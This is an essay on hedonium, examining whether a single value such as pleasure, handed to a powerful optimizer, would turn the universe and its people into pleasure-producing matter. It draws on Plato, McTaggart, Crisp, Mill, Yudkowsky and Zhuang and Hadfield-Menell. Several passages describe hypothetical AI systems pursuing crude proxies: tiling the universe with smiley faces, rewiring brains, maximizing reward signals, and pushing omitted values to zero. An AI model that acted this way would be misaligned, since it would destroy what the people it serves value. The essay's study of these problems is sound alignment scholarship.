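# Hedonium and the optimization of a single value

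## What hedonium is and how a single principle could lead to it

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource, such as energy, mass or computing power. It is discussed in philosophy and in writing about artificial intelligence because a simple theory of value seems to lead to it. Suppose that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake, and that an immensely capable agent tries to produce as much of it as possible. The agent would find the best pleasure-producing arrangement of matter and turn planets, stars and people into copies of it, since this would be more efficient than making people happier. Some take this outcome as proof that the theory has left out something of value. Others think it would be the best possible future and that people are wrong to be horrified by it.

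### The terms

Hedonism, in this debate, is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Hedonism* distinguishes this view from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain motivate people. It also has little to do with the everyday meaning of "hedonist". The philosopher Chris Heathwood points out in an encyclopedia article, also titled *Hedonism*, that hedonists count the pleasures of solving a problem, helping a friend or reading a novel along with those of chocolate and sex. But they deny that friendship or knowledge adds any value beyond the pleasure it brings.

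Philosophers disagree about what pleasure is, and the disagreement affects what hedonium would have to contain. On the felt-quality theory, pleasure is a distinctive feeling, which a mind could presumably have with very little else going on in it. On the attitudinal theory, an experience is pleasant because its subject likes or wants it. In Heathwood's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a subject has while believing they have it and wanting to have it. This requires a mind with beliefs and desires, so the smallest mind that can feel pleasure may not be very small.

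Hedonism alone is not enough to compare a world of a few happy minds with a world of many. That also requires a view about populations, and hedonism is usually paired with the total view, on which an outcome is better exactly when it contains a greater sum of welfare. Welfare is how well things go for a subject, expressed as a number when needed. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, writes the view as N × Q, the number of individuals times their average welfare. The total view ranks a world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 as equally good, because both total 1,000. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, another chapter of the same textbook, classical utilitarianism includes both hedonism and the total view.

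An optimizer is a system that picks whichever available option scores highest on its objective. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) call a machine that is extremely good at this a "superoptimizer" rather than a "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with other virtues. A superoptimizer with the goal of making paperclips need not be honest, modest, or even sentient, and it will not decide that it has made enough paperclips.

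Utilitronium is an older and broader term than hedonium. It means matter arranged to produce the most of whatever someone considers valuable, and hedonium is the hedonist's version of it. The discussion forum LessWrong added an entry on utilitronium in June 2010, with a note that the concept already appeared in comments on the site but was hard to find by searching the web. According to the entry, utilitronium is paperclips for an agent that cares only about paperclips, and for a classical utilitarian it would probably be computronium (matter organized for maximum computing power) running minds that feel as much pleasure as a mind can.

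The word "hedonium" appeared two years later in Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman defined it as computronium optimized for the most pleasure per unit of energy, and coined "dolorium" for the counterpart that produces the most pain. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits him with the word. Some writers say "orgasmium" instead.

### The argument in five steps

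The route from one principle to a universe of hedonium runs as follows.

1. Careful reflection reduces the many things people value to one principle, such as the total amount of pleasure.
2. Value under that principle adds up without limit, so that twice as much of the good thing is always twice as good.
3. Some arrangement of matter yields more of that value per unit of resource than any other.
4. An optimizer can find that arrangement and copy it at scale.
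5. So everything else, people included, is raw material.

We will call the claim in step 1 the reduction. The steps in the list do not depend on the principle being hedonism, though most of the literature discusses the hedonist version.

One reason to expect the reduction to succeed is that particular attachments look shaky once one asks where they came from. Loyalty to one's own group and a taste for the customs one grew up with seem to be products of evolution or culture that could as easily have been different. A LessWrong user commenting in *What is human morals and metamorals?* gives the example of people being most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, an evolved value that, in the commenter's view, most of the site's readers would rather be rid of. The commenter argues that nothing in evolution required our values to be consistent, so reflection keeps exposing conflicts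 between them. A principle like "more pleasure is better" seems less vulnerable to this kind of reflection, since pleasure feels good however we came to be capable of it. Heathwood describes a test that also favors pleasure. In it, someone has friendship, knowledge and achievement but enjoys none of it and is unmoved by it. It seems odd to insist that these things benefit her anyway. If every supposed good fails this test unless it is enjoyed, then only enjoyment is left as a good.

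That test is not enough to support step 1, because it concerns what is good for a person, which Heathwood separates from what makes the world better. He finds no matching argument for hedonism about the world, because a universe cannot find anything engaging or unengaging. He cites a comparison by W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century philosopher, between two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better. If they are right, justice has value in its own right. An optimizer that reshapes the universe needs a theory of what makes universes good, so one could be a hedonist about individual welfare and still reject step 1.

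A broader denial is called complexity of value. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health and truth as well as pleasure. The observation that evolved values conflict is compatible with this view. Conflict shows that some values must give way in some cases, which is far from showing that only one can remain.

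But an optimizer with several values may still pursue only one of them. Suppose reflection leaves two goods, pleasure and knowledge, and that an outcome's value is a weighted sum, 3p + 2k, where p and k are the resources that go to each. With 100 units to spend, an even split yields 250 and pleasure alone yields 300, so the optimizer spends everything on pleasure. If each good instead has diminishing returns, so that the value is 3√p + 2√k, the best split is about 69 units for pleasure and 31 for knowledge. According to the LessWrong entry on utilitronium, no homogeneous arrangement of matter will be optimal for more complex values. That is true if the values interact or have diminishing returns, but not if they simply add up as in the first formula. Even then, the optimizer might create a different kind of monoculture by settling on one small, varied civilization and copying it everywhere.

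So a great deal rests on step 2, the claim that value is linear (twice the resources always give twice the value). The total view makes it so if the second half of the universe can hold as many equally happy minds as the first. *Population Ethics* sets out the main rivals, and they differ in how much they would help:

- *Variable value theories* replace N with a function f(N) that flattens out towards a ceiling, so that each additional happy mind adds less than the one before. This makes value bounded. If pleasure is the only value, though, an optimizer still prefers slightly more of it to slightly less, and nothing else competes for the matter. A ceiling protects other things only if something else of value is there to take over as the returns shrink.
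- *Critical level theories* subtract a threshold α from everyone's welfare, which gives N × (Q − α). The line is still straight, and minds in constant bliss would presumably sit far above any threshold, so the argument goes through as before.
- *The average view* counts only Q. It sounds like a defence, since copying a mind does nothing for the average when all minds are alike. But take 10 billion people at level 10 and add 990 billion minds at level 1,000. The average rises to about 990.
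- *Person-affecting views* deny that there is any reason, apart from effects on others, to add happy lives to the world. These do block the mass production of new blissful minds. An optimizer could still go to work on the people who already exist, and Muehlhauser and Helm describe a machine that restructures human brains to take maximum pleasure in one easily supplied experience, such as lying immobile on the ground.

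Step 3 says that some arrangement of matter is best. Shulman gives a reason to think that present life is nowhere near it. The Sun puts out orders of magnitude more energy than all life on Earth uses, and efficient computers could emulate animal nervous systems with far less energy than the animals need. Software with only the features that maximize pleasure would be more efficient still. If a civilization used even a modest share of a galaxy's resources for hedonium, he concludes, human and animal life would contribute a negligible part of the total pleasure. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) describes how a pleasure-maximizing AI might save resources by leaving out memory, language and sensory perception, among other things. All of this assumes that a computation can have feelings. If only living brains can, the best arrangement is some kind of brain tissue, and the gap between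 it and ordinary life would be much narrower. Step 3 would fail if pleasure had value only as part of a whole life, because no separate unit of pleasure would then be worth multiplying. It would also be in doubt if an exact copy of a blissful state added no value.

Step 4 is about power, and it fails if nobody ever builds such an optimizer, if the technology for hedonium turns out to be impossible, or if no single agent gets enough control to carry the project through. A commenter on Shulman's post argued for the last possibility. If space colonization is an open competition, the commenter reasoned, selection will favour whoever is best at reproducing, and those who use their resources for bliss will lose out to those who use them to expand. The commenter expected only small quantities of hedonium in such a future.

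Bostrom argues that existing human brains are not the most efficient producers of pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die" (quoted in Olle Häggström, 2014, *Superintelligence odds and ends II*). This conclusion needs one more assumption than the first four steps supply. Hedonism and the total view rank outcomes, but they don't imply that any means of reaching the best outcome is permissible. Someone could hold that a universe of hedonium would be best and also that killing people to create it is forbidden, just as many people think it wrong to kill one person for organs that would save five. Step 5 follows only for an agent without such limits, and an optimizer, as defined above, has none unless someone has written them into its objective or removed the options that would violate them.

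### Refutation or discovery

According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people who accept the prediction think the outcome would be good, while others use it as evidence that human values do not all reduce to happiness.

Muehlhauser and Helm argue for the second position with a story. An unstoppable genie announces that in fifty years it will return and enforce throughout the universe whatever consistent set of moral principles you give it. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, it fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. Most people recoil from this outcome, and Muehlhauser and Helm infer that pleasure is not the only thing we value. On this reading, the later steps look sound but the result is unacceptable, so the reduction in step 1 must be false.

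The opposite reading accepts the reduction and dismisses people's aversion to its conclusion. David Pearce, a utilitarian philosopher, comes close to this view in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019). He suggests that classical utilitarianism may carry the disguised implication that we should convert the world into utilitronium, and asks whether it is so outrageous to see the history of life so far as a stepping stone to cosmic bliss. He does not recommend starting now, and says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians should work for lives animated by gradients of intelligent bliss. Pearce thinks utilitronium appeals to almost no one because people anticipate losing themselves, since undifferentiated bliss made from a person's matter would not, intuitively, be that person.

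I doubt that this is the whole source of the recoil. If it is, the recoil reflects our attachment to ourselves and is no evidence about which universe is better. But plenty of people would still choose a civilization over hedonium for a distant region that never held anyone they know. Defenders of hedonium then need a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because its cause had no connection with its truth. Heathwood mentions some candidates, such as the suggestion that we mistake reliable causes of pleasure for things good in themselves.

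The two sides may also be partly addressing different questions, since Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion is about what people value, while Pearce asks what is worth wanting. People could value much more than pleasure and be wrong to do so. The reduction is a claim about people's values after proper reflection, so the dispute is about whether people reflecting on their values must accept the recoil as evidence or should correct it.

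Both readings assume that the optimizer has understood pleasure correctly and is producing it. A different fear, easily confused with this one, is that someone will mistakenly give an AI a crude stand-in for happiness. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagines an AI that learns its goals from examples of smiling humans. At first it makes people smile, and everyone is pleased with it. Once it is intelligent enough, it tiles the universe with microscopic smiley faces. According to *Happiness maximizer*, an article by Yudkowsky and others, an early proposal did suggest training AIs on pictures of smiling faces. Bostrom explains that a better definition is hard to supply because programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the definition must ultimately be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

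A convinced hedonist would be as appalled by the smiley faces as anyone else, because nothing in them feels pleasure. Asking whether a hedonist would object is a fair way to tell which worry a scenario raises, though the answer is not always clear. Muehlhauser and Helm also consider a machine whose makers define pleasure as any reward signal, in a brain or in software. It might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its own signal to the highest number it can, but the definition leaves open whether any of them feels good.

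## The oyster's life of endless mild pleasure

Philosophers were arguing about lives of pure, simple pleasure long before anyone imagined an optimizer filling a universe with them. They asked whether a single creature's life is good if it contains only pleasure, and whether enough of that life would be better than the life of a person.

### Plato's mollusc

In Plato's *Philebus* (Harold North Fowler's translation, 1925), Socrates examines the claim that pleasure is the good. He and his partner Protarchus first agree that the good must be sufficient, so that someone who has it needs nothing else. They then test the claim by imagining a life with all of the pleasure and none of the wisdom, and asking whether anything is missing.

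Protarchus is confident at first that he would have everything if he enjoyed the greatest pleasures all his life. Socrates then imagines taking away the rest of Protarchus's mind, one part at a time. Without knowledge or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall past pleasures, and without the power to calculate he could not look forward to future ones. His life would be that "of a mollusc or some other shell-fish like the oyster". Protarchus has no reply. He finds a life of thought without any pleasure just as undesirable, and says that everyone would prefer a mixture of the two. Socrates concludes that pleasure is not the good, because a life of pleasure alone needs something more.

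In *Hedonism*, Heathwood answers for the hedonist that remembering, anticipating and appreciating pleasures are themselves pleasant. A life that includes them therefore typically contains more pleasure, and a hedonist can prefer the mixed life without giving up the theory. But this answer works only if the mixed life does contain more pleasure. Socrates offered Protarchus the greatest pleasures, and if they are already as great as pleasures can be, remembering them would not add any pleasure.

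Socrates' point about knowledge is weaker than it looks, since a creature might enjoy something without knowing that it does. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, distinguishes feeling a pleasure from being aware of it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which someone stops noticing the whine of a refrigerator and realizes how unpleasant it was only when the compressor stops. If an unpleasant experience can go unnoticed, a pleasant one presumably can too. On Heathwood's attitudinal theory, however, a creature that cannot believe or want anything feels no pleasure, so the life Socrates describes is impossible.

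### Haydn and the oyster

Plato's mollusc has the greatest pleasures, but the British idealist philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a longer-lived creature with very faint ones. In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), he compared a million years of human life at its richest with an "oyster-like" life that had very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that if the oyster-like life went on long enough, it would be the better of the two, and eventually a million times better. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, adapts the case by giving the human a normal lifespan of eighty-five or ninety years and the oyster no pain at all.

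Roger Crisp turned the comparison into a choice in his book *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). You are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. In the passage that BLTC Research reproduces, Crisp likens the oyster's pleasure to that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you choose Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

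Suppose Haydn's life contains 100 units of welfare a year and the oyster's contains 0.1. Haydn's 77 years come to 7,700 units. The oyster reaches that total after 77,000 years and exceeds it from then on.

Raising Haydn's figure above 100 or lowering the oyster's below 0.1 would only delay the point at which the oyster draws level. If Haydn gets h units a year and the oyster gets o, the oyster catches up after 77 × h ÷ o years, which is finite for any h and for any o above zero.

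| Haydn's welfare per year | Oyster's welfare per year | Oyster draws level after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 77,000 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 77 million years |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 77 million years |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 77 billion years |

Setting o to zero would keep the value of the oyster's life from growing with its length, but a hedonist can't do this, because it would make even an afternoon of mild pleasure worthless.

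Abandoning hedonism does not help much either. If Haydn's knowledge and achievements are good in themselves, each year of his life is worth more, and the oyster needs longer to match him. Heathwood points out that the case challenges everyone, because any plausible theory of welfare gives some value to sensory pleasure. McTaggart himself was not a hedonist. So refusing the oyster's life does not yet show that anything is wrong with hedonism in particular.

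The result comes from additivity over time, the assumption that each further year of the same pleasure adds as much to a life as the year before. This is the claim that value is linear, applied to one life instead of a universe. Kraut lists several ways to deny the assumption. The oyster's pleasure might stop being good for it after some number of days or years, or it might stay good but add less and less. If each year adds 99.9% of what the previous year added, for instance, the oyster's total approaches 100 units, far below Haydn's.

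Shrinking returns alone would not keep the oyster behind Haydn forever. Suppose the second year adds half as much as the first, the third year a third as much, and so on. The total still grows without limit, so the oyster eventually overtakes Haydn, although the number of years it needs has more than 33,000 digits. To stay behind, the oyster's total must have a limit no higher than Haydn's 7,700. The argument also needs a reason why Haydn's own pleasures don't reach a similar limit within his lifetime.

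Kraut also considers the idea that an oyster's welfare does not add up over time. An oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts. It has one good now and another later, but it cannot add them together or care about the sum. But the same seems true of newborn babies and many animals, and most people think that a longer happy life is better for a baby or a mouse than a shorter one.

### Ranking pleasures

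A hedonist who rejects the oyster's life needs a reason that concerns pleasure. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known one in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Most readers take Mill to be rejecting the view that a pleasure's value is proportional to its intensity multiplied by its duration, as Beaumont describes in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*. Mill added quality as a third factor. He thought that pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are worth much more, as pleasures, than those of mere sensation, and that people who have experienced both kinds choose accordingly. If some of Haydn's pleasures are worth more than any amount of the oyster's, the oyster's life is worth less than Haydn's however long it lasts.

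Kraut favours a similar answer without the hedonism. He thinks welfare consists of good experiences, of which pleasure is only one ingredient, and that some goods are of a higher order than others. Enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, just as a student who writes many C papers never equals one who writes fewer A papers. Kraut does not think this needs an explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and he judges from experience that no amount of it would make up for missing the best of human life.

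The long-standing objection to Mill's answer is that it is no longer hedonism. If intensity and duration settle how pleasant an experience is, any value that quality adds must come from something other than pleasantness. In *Well-Being*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp notes that Mill could reply that a pleasure's nobility makes it more pleasant, and that only its pleasantness gives it value. But Crisp wonders how nobility could affect pleasantness, and why Mill didn't simply count nobility as a good.

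Another difficulty also applies to Kraut's version. A long series of experiences could start with composing a string quartet and end with the warm bath, each one barely worse than the one before. If no amount of the bath can match the quartet, then the series must contain an experience that no amount of the next one can match. Otherwise a large amount of the second experience would match the first, a larger amount of the third would match that, and so on down to the bath. Such a sharp break between two almost equally good experiences is hard to believe.

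Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill does not need such a break to answer Crisp's case. On this reading, quality and quantity trade off against each other, as they do when someone buys wine. If the rate of exchange is fixed, quality raises the value of Haydn's life, but the oyster's life still overtakes it eventually. For Haydn's life to remain better, the rate would have to keep rising as the oyster's life gets longer.

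Bramble thinks that bodily pleasures are easy to notice but not especially pleasurable, and that love, learning and art give much more pleasure than people notice, because their pleasures tend to build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience and direct attention away from themselves. This may well be a good reason to give Haydn more than 100 units a year, but as the table shows, the oyster eventually overtakes him whatever the yearly figure.

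Even if Mill is right, his answer gives less protection against hedonium than it appears to, because an optimizer that accepted his ranking would switch from producing the pleasure of a warm bath to producing copies of the highest pleasure it could find.

### Discounting repetition

Bramble's second argument does reject additivity. He claims that purely repeated pleasures, those that bring nothing qualitatively new in pleasurableness into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to that person's lifetime welfare. His example is Porky, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no friends, no interesting knowledge and no other pleasures. Bramble thinks that Porky's life is not high in welfare however long it lasts, because bodily pleasures soon become more of the same, whereas coming to love a second person is different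 from coming to love the first.

Heathwood objects that Porky could move to new farms, find partners among other animals, and add drugs and equipment. Bramble replies that these would mostly be new ways to get the same pleasures.

Bramble's theory does not assign numbers, but suppose the oyster's mild pleasure offers nothing new after one year, when its life is worth 0.1 units. Its life is still worth 0.1 units after a billion years, so Haydn's life remains better however long the oyster lives.

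The obvious problem with Bramble's view is that many good things in ordinary life are repetitions. He gives examples himself. Mary enjoys her coffee every morning, and a man stops to smell a gardenia, his favourite flower, for the hundredth time and is glad to be alive. Bramble answers that such pleasures are often subtly new, because the company or the setting has changed, and that even exact repeats can be useful by relaxing people or keeping them going until something new comes along. But if Mary's coffee really is the same every time, he has to say that enjoying it again adds nothing in itself to her life.

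In summarizing his theory, Bramble treats pain the same way as pleasure, so pain makes a life worse only if it is of a new kind or a higher degree. A creature that felt the same ache for 77,000 years would then be no worse off than one that felt it for a day. Bramble could say that long suffering brings humans fear and despair, which are new pains. But an oyster would feel neither, and it still seems terrible to leave it aching for 77,000 years. Many people will find what the theory implies about pain harder to accept than McTaggart's conclusion.

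Bramble's answer also fails when the repetitions occur in different subjects. A pleasure is new if the individual has not felt it before, so the warm bath is new to every oyster that has never had one. If 77,001 oysters live for one year each, none of them repeats a pleasure, and on the total view they add up to 7,700.1 units, slightly more than Haydn's total. An optimizer that combined Bramble's theory with the total view would do better to replace an oyster whose pleasures had started to repeat than to keep it alive.

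McTaggart's view avoids this odd result. In *The Individualism of Value* (1908) he argued that the goodness in the universe consists of many separate values, which can be added up but form only a "mere aggregate". On this view, 77,000 years of faint pleasure have the same total value whether they belong to one oyster or are divided among many.

In a footnote, Bramble considers two people whose experiences are identical from birth to death, and says he is tempted to think that there would be only one individual, since there would be only one stream of experience. If he is right, a perfect copy of an oyster adds nothing. But an optimizer could get around this by varying something trivial, such as how warm the water feels at one moment in each oyster's life. The claim that a world gains little from its millionth similar oyster needs a further principle about populations. The Saturation View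 offers one, which applies a preference for variety to whole worlds.

### Accepting the result

McTaggart thought the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough, and Crisp reports in the encyclopedia that some people are ready to agree. People who accept this don't need a sharp break between neighbouring pleasures, and they can say that a long ache is worse than a short one. But they also have to say that the soul who picks Haydn is making a mistake, and so is anyone with forty good years ahead who would refuse, for their own sake, to swap them for a long enough time in the bath.

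Those who think the oyster's life is better also have to explain why so many people choose Haydn's. People may be imagining boredom, which the oyster never feels. Or they may choose Haydn because nobody can picture 77,000 years, let alone 77 billion. Crisp says that many would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length. This would be expected if the goods in Haydn's life belong to a higher order, but also if people can't imagine the difference between very long times. So if people keep choosing Haydn as the years increase, that is weak evidence for either side.

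Pearce explains the aversion to utilitronium by saying that people anticipate losing themselves. This does not fit Crisp's case very well, because his soul has no life yet and loses nothing by becoming an oyster. Readers may still imagine themselves turning into one, but the story gives them less reason to, and many choose Haydn's life anyway.

### From the oyster to hedonium

Unlike the oyster's faint pleasure, hedonium's would be as strong as possible. A creature with 1,000 units a year would exceed Haydn's total in less than eight years, so it would not need an enormous lifespan. Someone who rejects the oyster's life only because its pleasure is so mild therefore has no objection to hedonium. Plato's mollusc is closer to hedonium, since it has the greatest pleasures and still seems to lack something.

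Apart from the faintness of its pleasure, the oyster's life puts people off because it is simple at every moment and every moment is like the last. Thomas Hurka, replying to Kraut's lectures, compared a human life to an opera and an oyster's to a tin whistle song, according to Stanford Ethics in Society. He thought that Kraut cared about the appearance of richness and variety, while he himself wanted the novelty and variety to be real. A life can be repetitive without being simple, just as an opera played over and over is still rich at each moment. The oyster's life is both, so a preference for Haydn's life doesn't show which feature people object to.

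A soul that chooses the oyster's life also takes nothing from Haydn or anyone else, whereas an optimizer making hedonium would kill people and use them as raw material. Some of the horror at hedonium is surely horror at the killing, which the oyster's life doesn't involve. People who prefer Haydn's life are judging which life they would rather have, and they can do so without thinking that adding a few million contented oysters would make Haydn's world worse.

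## One best experience replayed forever

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known argument against the reduction involves a life as repetitive as the oyster's, but one that need not be as simple. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to keep doing the same thing. The mind finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out in space as it can reach. The experience can be as rich as anyone likes, such as the moment when a scientist finally understands something after years of work and turns to tell a friend.

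This mind has nearly all the values people have, so it is not a hedonist. That makes the case a stronger objection to reducing all value to pleasure, which discards every other value. If a future goes wrong because a mind lacks one human value, a mind that values only pleasure is unlikely to do better.

Yudkowsky describes two more minds of this kind. One has the feelings people most enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The other makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether such a mind is possible. A hedonist would agree with him that its future is worthless, because it contains no pleasure, but would disagree about the other two minds, whose futures are full of pleasure.

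### The case against a single principle

Yudkowsky had begun making this case in November 2007, in an essay about a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock expected that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real discovery would not be able to compete. Yudkowsky surprised him by saying he would make sure never to take them, even though he accepted that they might be more fun than science.

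Yudkowsky argues that people do not act for the sake of every consequence their actions have, so the fact that most things they choose make them happy does not show that happiness is their only reason for choosing. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post will feel less pain, but the relief need not be the main reason for taking it. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts in any decision, which he thinks is hard to do.

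He also concedes much to the hedonist. He sees no value in art that nobody ever looks at, such as a screensaver running in a closed room, and everything he can think of that he values involves someone's experience. But he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it, and he also cares whether people reached their happiness through their own efforts.

Soon afterwards, in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), he wrote about people who believe they have found the one principle behind all values and would give it to a superintelligent AI as its only goal. He thinks human values are numerous and separate. A mother loves her daughter without deriving that love from anything else she values, and evolution has left people with "a thousand shards of desire" like this one. He doesn't expect to compress them into a simple goal, just as he wouldn't expect to compress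 a large computer file to 10 bits.

*Fake Utility Functions* also contains a test of whether people really hold the principle they recommend. Suppose someone wants an AI to maximize complexity, and defends this by saying that the bond between parent and child is complex, so the AI would encourage it. An AI that was really searching for complexity would also check whether anything else was more complex than parental love. The defence also shows that the person values parental love and chose complexity as a way to get it. Someone who valued complexity itself would have to say that a mother's love matters only because it makes the world more complex.

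A consistent hedonist passes this test. Hedonists say that friendship and knowledge are good only for the pleasure they bring, and those who welcome hedonium accept this principle even when following it would preserve nothing familiar. People fail the test if they want to maximize happiness because they are picturing cheerful families and flourishing arts.

Put together, the essays amount to the following argument.

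1. People value many things for their own sake, and these values do not derive from one another or from pleasure.
2. An optimizer will give up any amount of something its objective omits for the slightest gain in something its objective includes.
3. Some human values are critical, in that a future without one of them has almost no worth, however much it contains of everything else.
4. An objective that counts only pleasure omits critical values, such as novelty and real achievement.
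5. So an optimizer with that objective would produce a future of almost no worth.

*Fake Utility Functions* presents premise 1 as a descriptive fact about human beings, but the reduction is about their values after reflection. A commenter on the essay recommends trying to compress one's own morality into as few explicit values as possible, then checking where the short version differs from the original. The commenter often, but not always, concludes that the original should change. If reflection commonly works like that, the number of values people have now is weak evidence of how many they would keep.

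### Why maximizing leads to extremes

Someone today who cared only about pleasure would probably still have friends and read books, because these are among the best sources of pleasure available. An optimizer that can design minds from scratch can produce the pleasure of friendship without the friend, and it will do so if the friend uses resources that could yield more pleasure elsewhere. Its objective gives friendship itself zero weight, so each unit of resources it moves from friendship to pleasure raises its score, and it will keep moving them until friendship has none left.

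In an example invented for this report, an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide among pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and each unit produces one unit of any of them. If the optimizer counts only pleasure, it puts all 100 units into pleasure. The table scores this choice and an equal split under three hypotheses about what is valuable.

| Hypothesis about true value | 100 on pleasure | 33.3 on each |
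|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | 100 | 33.3 |
| Sum of the square roots of the three amounts | 10 | 17.3 |
| Cube root of the product of the three amounts | 0 | 33.3 |

The rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row. In the second row, each good has diminishing returns, so the equal split is the best possible, and the optimizer achieves 58% of its value. In the third row, the goods have value only in combination, so the pleasure is worth nothing if knowledge or friendship is completely absent. If the first row is correct, however, the equal split loses two thirds of the value.

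The same example shows that value can be complex without being fragile. Suppose the optimizer counts pleasure and knowledge but leaves out friendship, so it spends 50 units on each of the first two. By the square-root formula, this scores 14.1 out of a possible 17.3, a loss of 18%. With ten goods instead of three, leaving out one would lower the score by only 5%. By the product formula, leaving out one good reduces the score to zero, however many others are included. A long list of human values therefore supports premise 3 only if the values also combine in a way that makes the total fragile, as they do in the product formula.

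Yudkowsky says discovery must be both real and enjoyed to have its full value, which is an example of goods that combine. He does not think all goods combine this way. According to *Value is Fragile*, leaving out a single component of value would destroy all value in some cases but not in others.

### Whether novelty is critical

Yudkowsky counts novelty among the critical values and expects a future without it to be dull and pointless. One test is to compare the replayed experience with an empty universe. If novelty multiplies the other values, removing it leaves almost nothing, so the two are about equally good, even though one contains someone in bliss. Many people who dislike the replay would still choose it over nothing, which suggests that they treat novelty more like one term in a sum. They can still think the replay is a terrible waste compared with what the same resources could have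 produced, and "almost nothing of worth" may mean only that.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the lack of boredom. A mind with all the other human values would still seek a good deal of variety. It would care about knowledge, and nobody can discover the same thing twice without forgetting it in between. It would also care about other people, who do get bored, and about their freedom to live as they choose. To settle on one experience, the mind would have to value these things only as parts of a single moment, and it might have to lose its memory after each replay. The lack of boredom would then be one of several ways its values differed from human ones.

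Yudkowsky argues that most optimizers would explore only as much as was useful and spend most of their time on the best option they had found so far. He is answering the argument that some novelty might survive because every intelligent agent has to try new things to find out which is best, and so might have something like boredom.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an agent has a million turns, each untried experience is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the agent decides in advance how many to try. It does best by trying about 1,400, by which point it can expect to have found an experience worth more than 0.999. It then repeats that experience for the remaining 998,600 turns. Given a hundred times as many turns, it would try only about ten times as many experiences.

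Unlike this agent, people want new things for their own sake. But they don't tire of breathing, and many happily reread a favourite book. Anyone who treats novelty as valuable in itself therefore has to specify which repetitions are a loss, as the Saturation View tries to do.

### A theorem about what an objective omits

The pattern in the three-goods example is an instance of an older, more general result that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U and a constraint function C both increase when any attribute increases. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

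The person can change the world only through a robot. They give it an objective that includes J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and that rises when any included attribute increases. The robot moves the world through feasible states until the objective reaches its maximum, or keeps raising it without limit if it has no maximum.

According to the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its minimum. The proof is short. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it a little and use the slack to raise an attribute that its objective includes. This would increase its score, so the world could not have been in a final state.

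Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this is unsurprising, and that the final state may not be a bad one. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which a bad outcome is certain. It requires that for every level of utility u, however low, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Under that condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility down to u or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, there is some incomplete objective that a robot can maximize while the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

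Compactness is guaranteed if U and C are each sums with one term per attribute, if every increase in an attribute uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint, and if an attribute's benefit per unit of constraint used shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The paper's worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers tell the system to pursue only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and zero for the other two. Total utility is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four were equal.

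How far this carries over to hedonium depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. The first theorem fits well if people value novelty, knowledge and friendship for their own sake, since a pleasure maximizer would have no reason to devote resources to them beyond what producing pleasure required. The second theorem is harder to apply because it guarantees enormous losses only if an omitted attribute can become enormously bad, and it is hard to see how there could be less than no knowledge. For the same reason, the square-root score in the table stops at 10. Suffering is the clearest example of something that can keep getting worse, but hedonists do not omit it.

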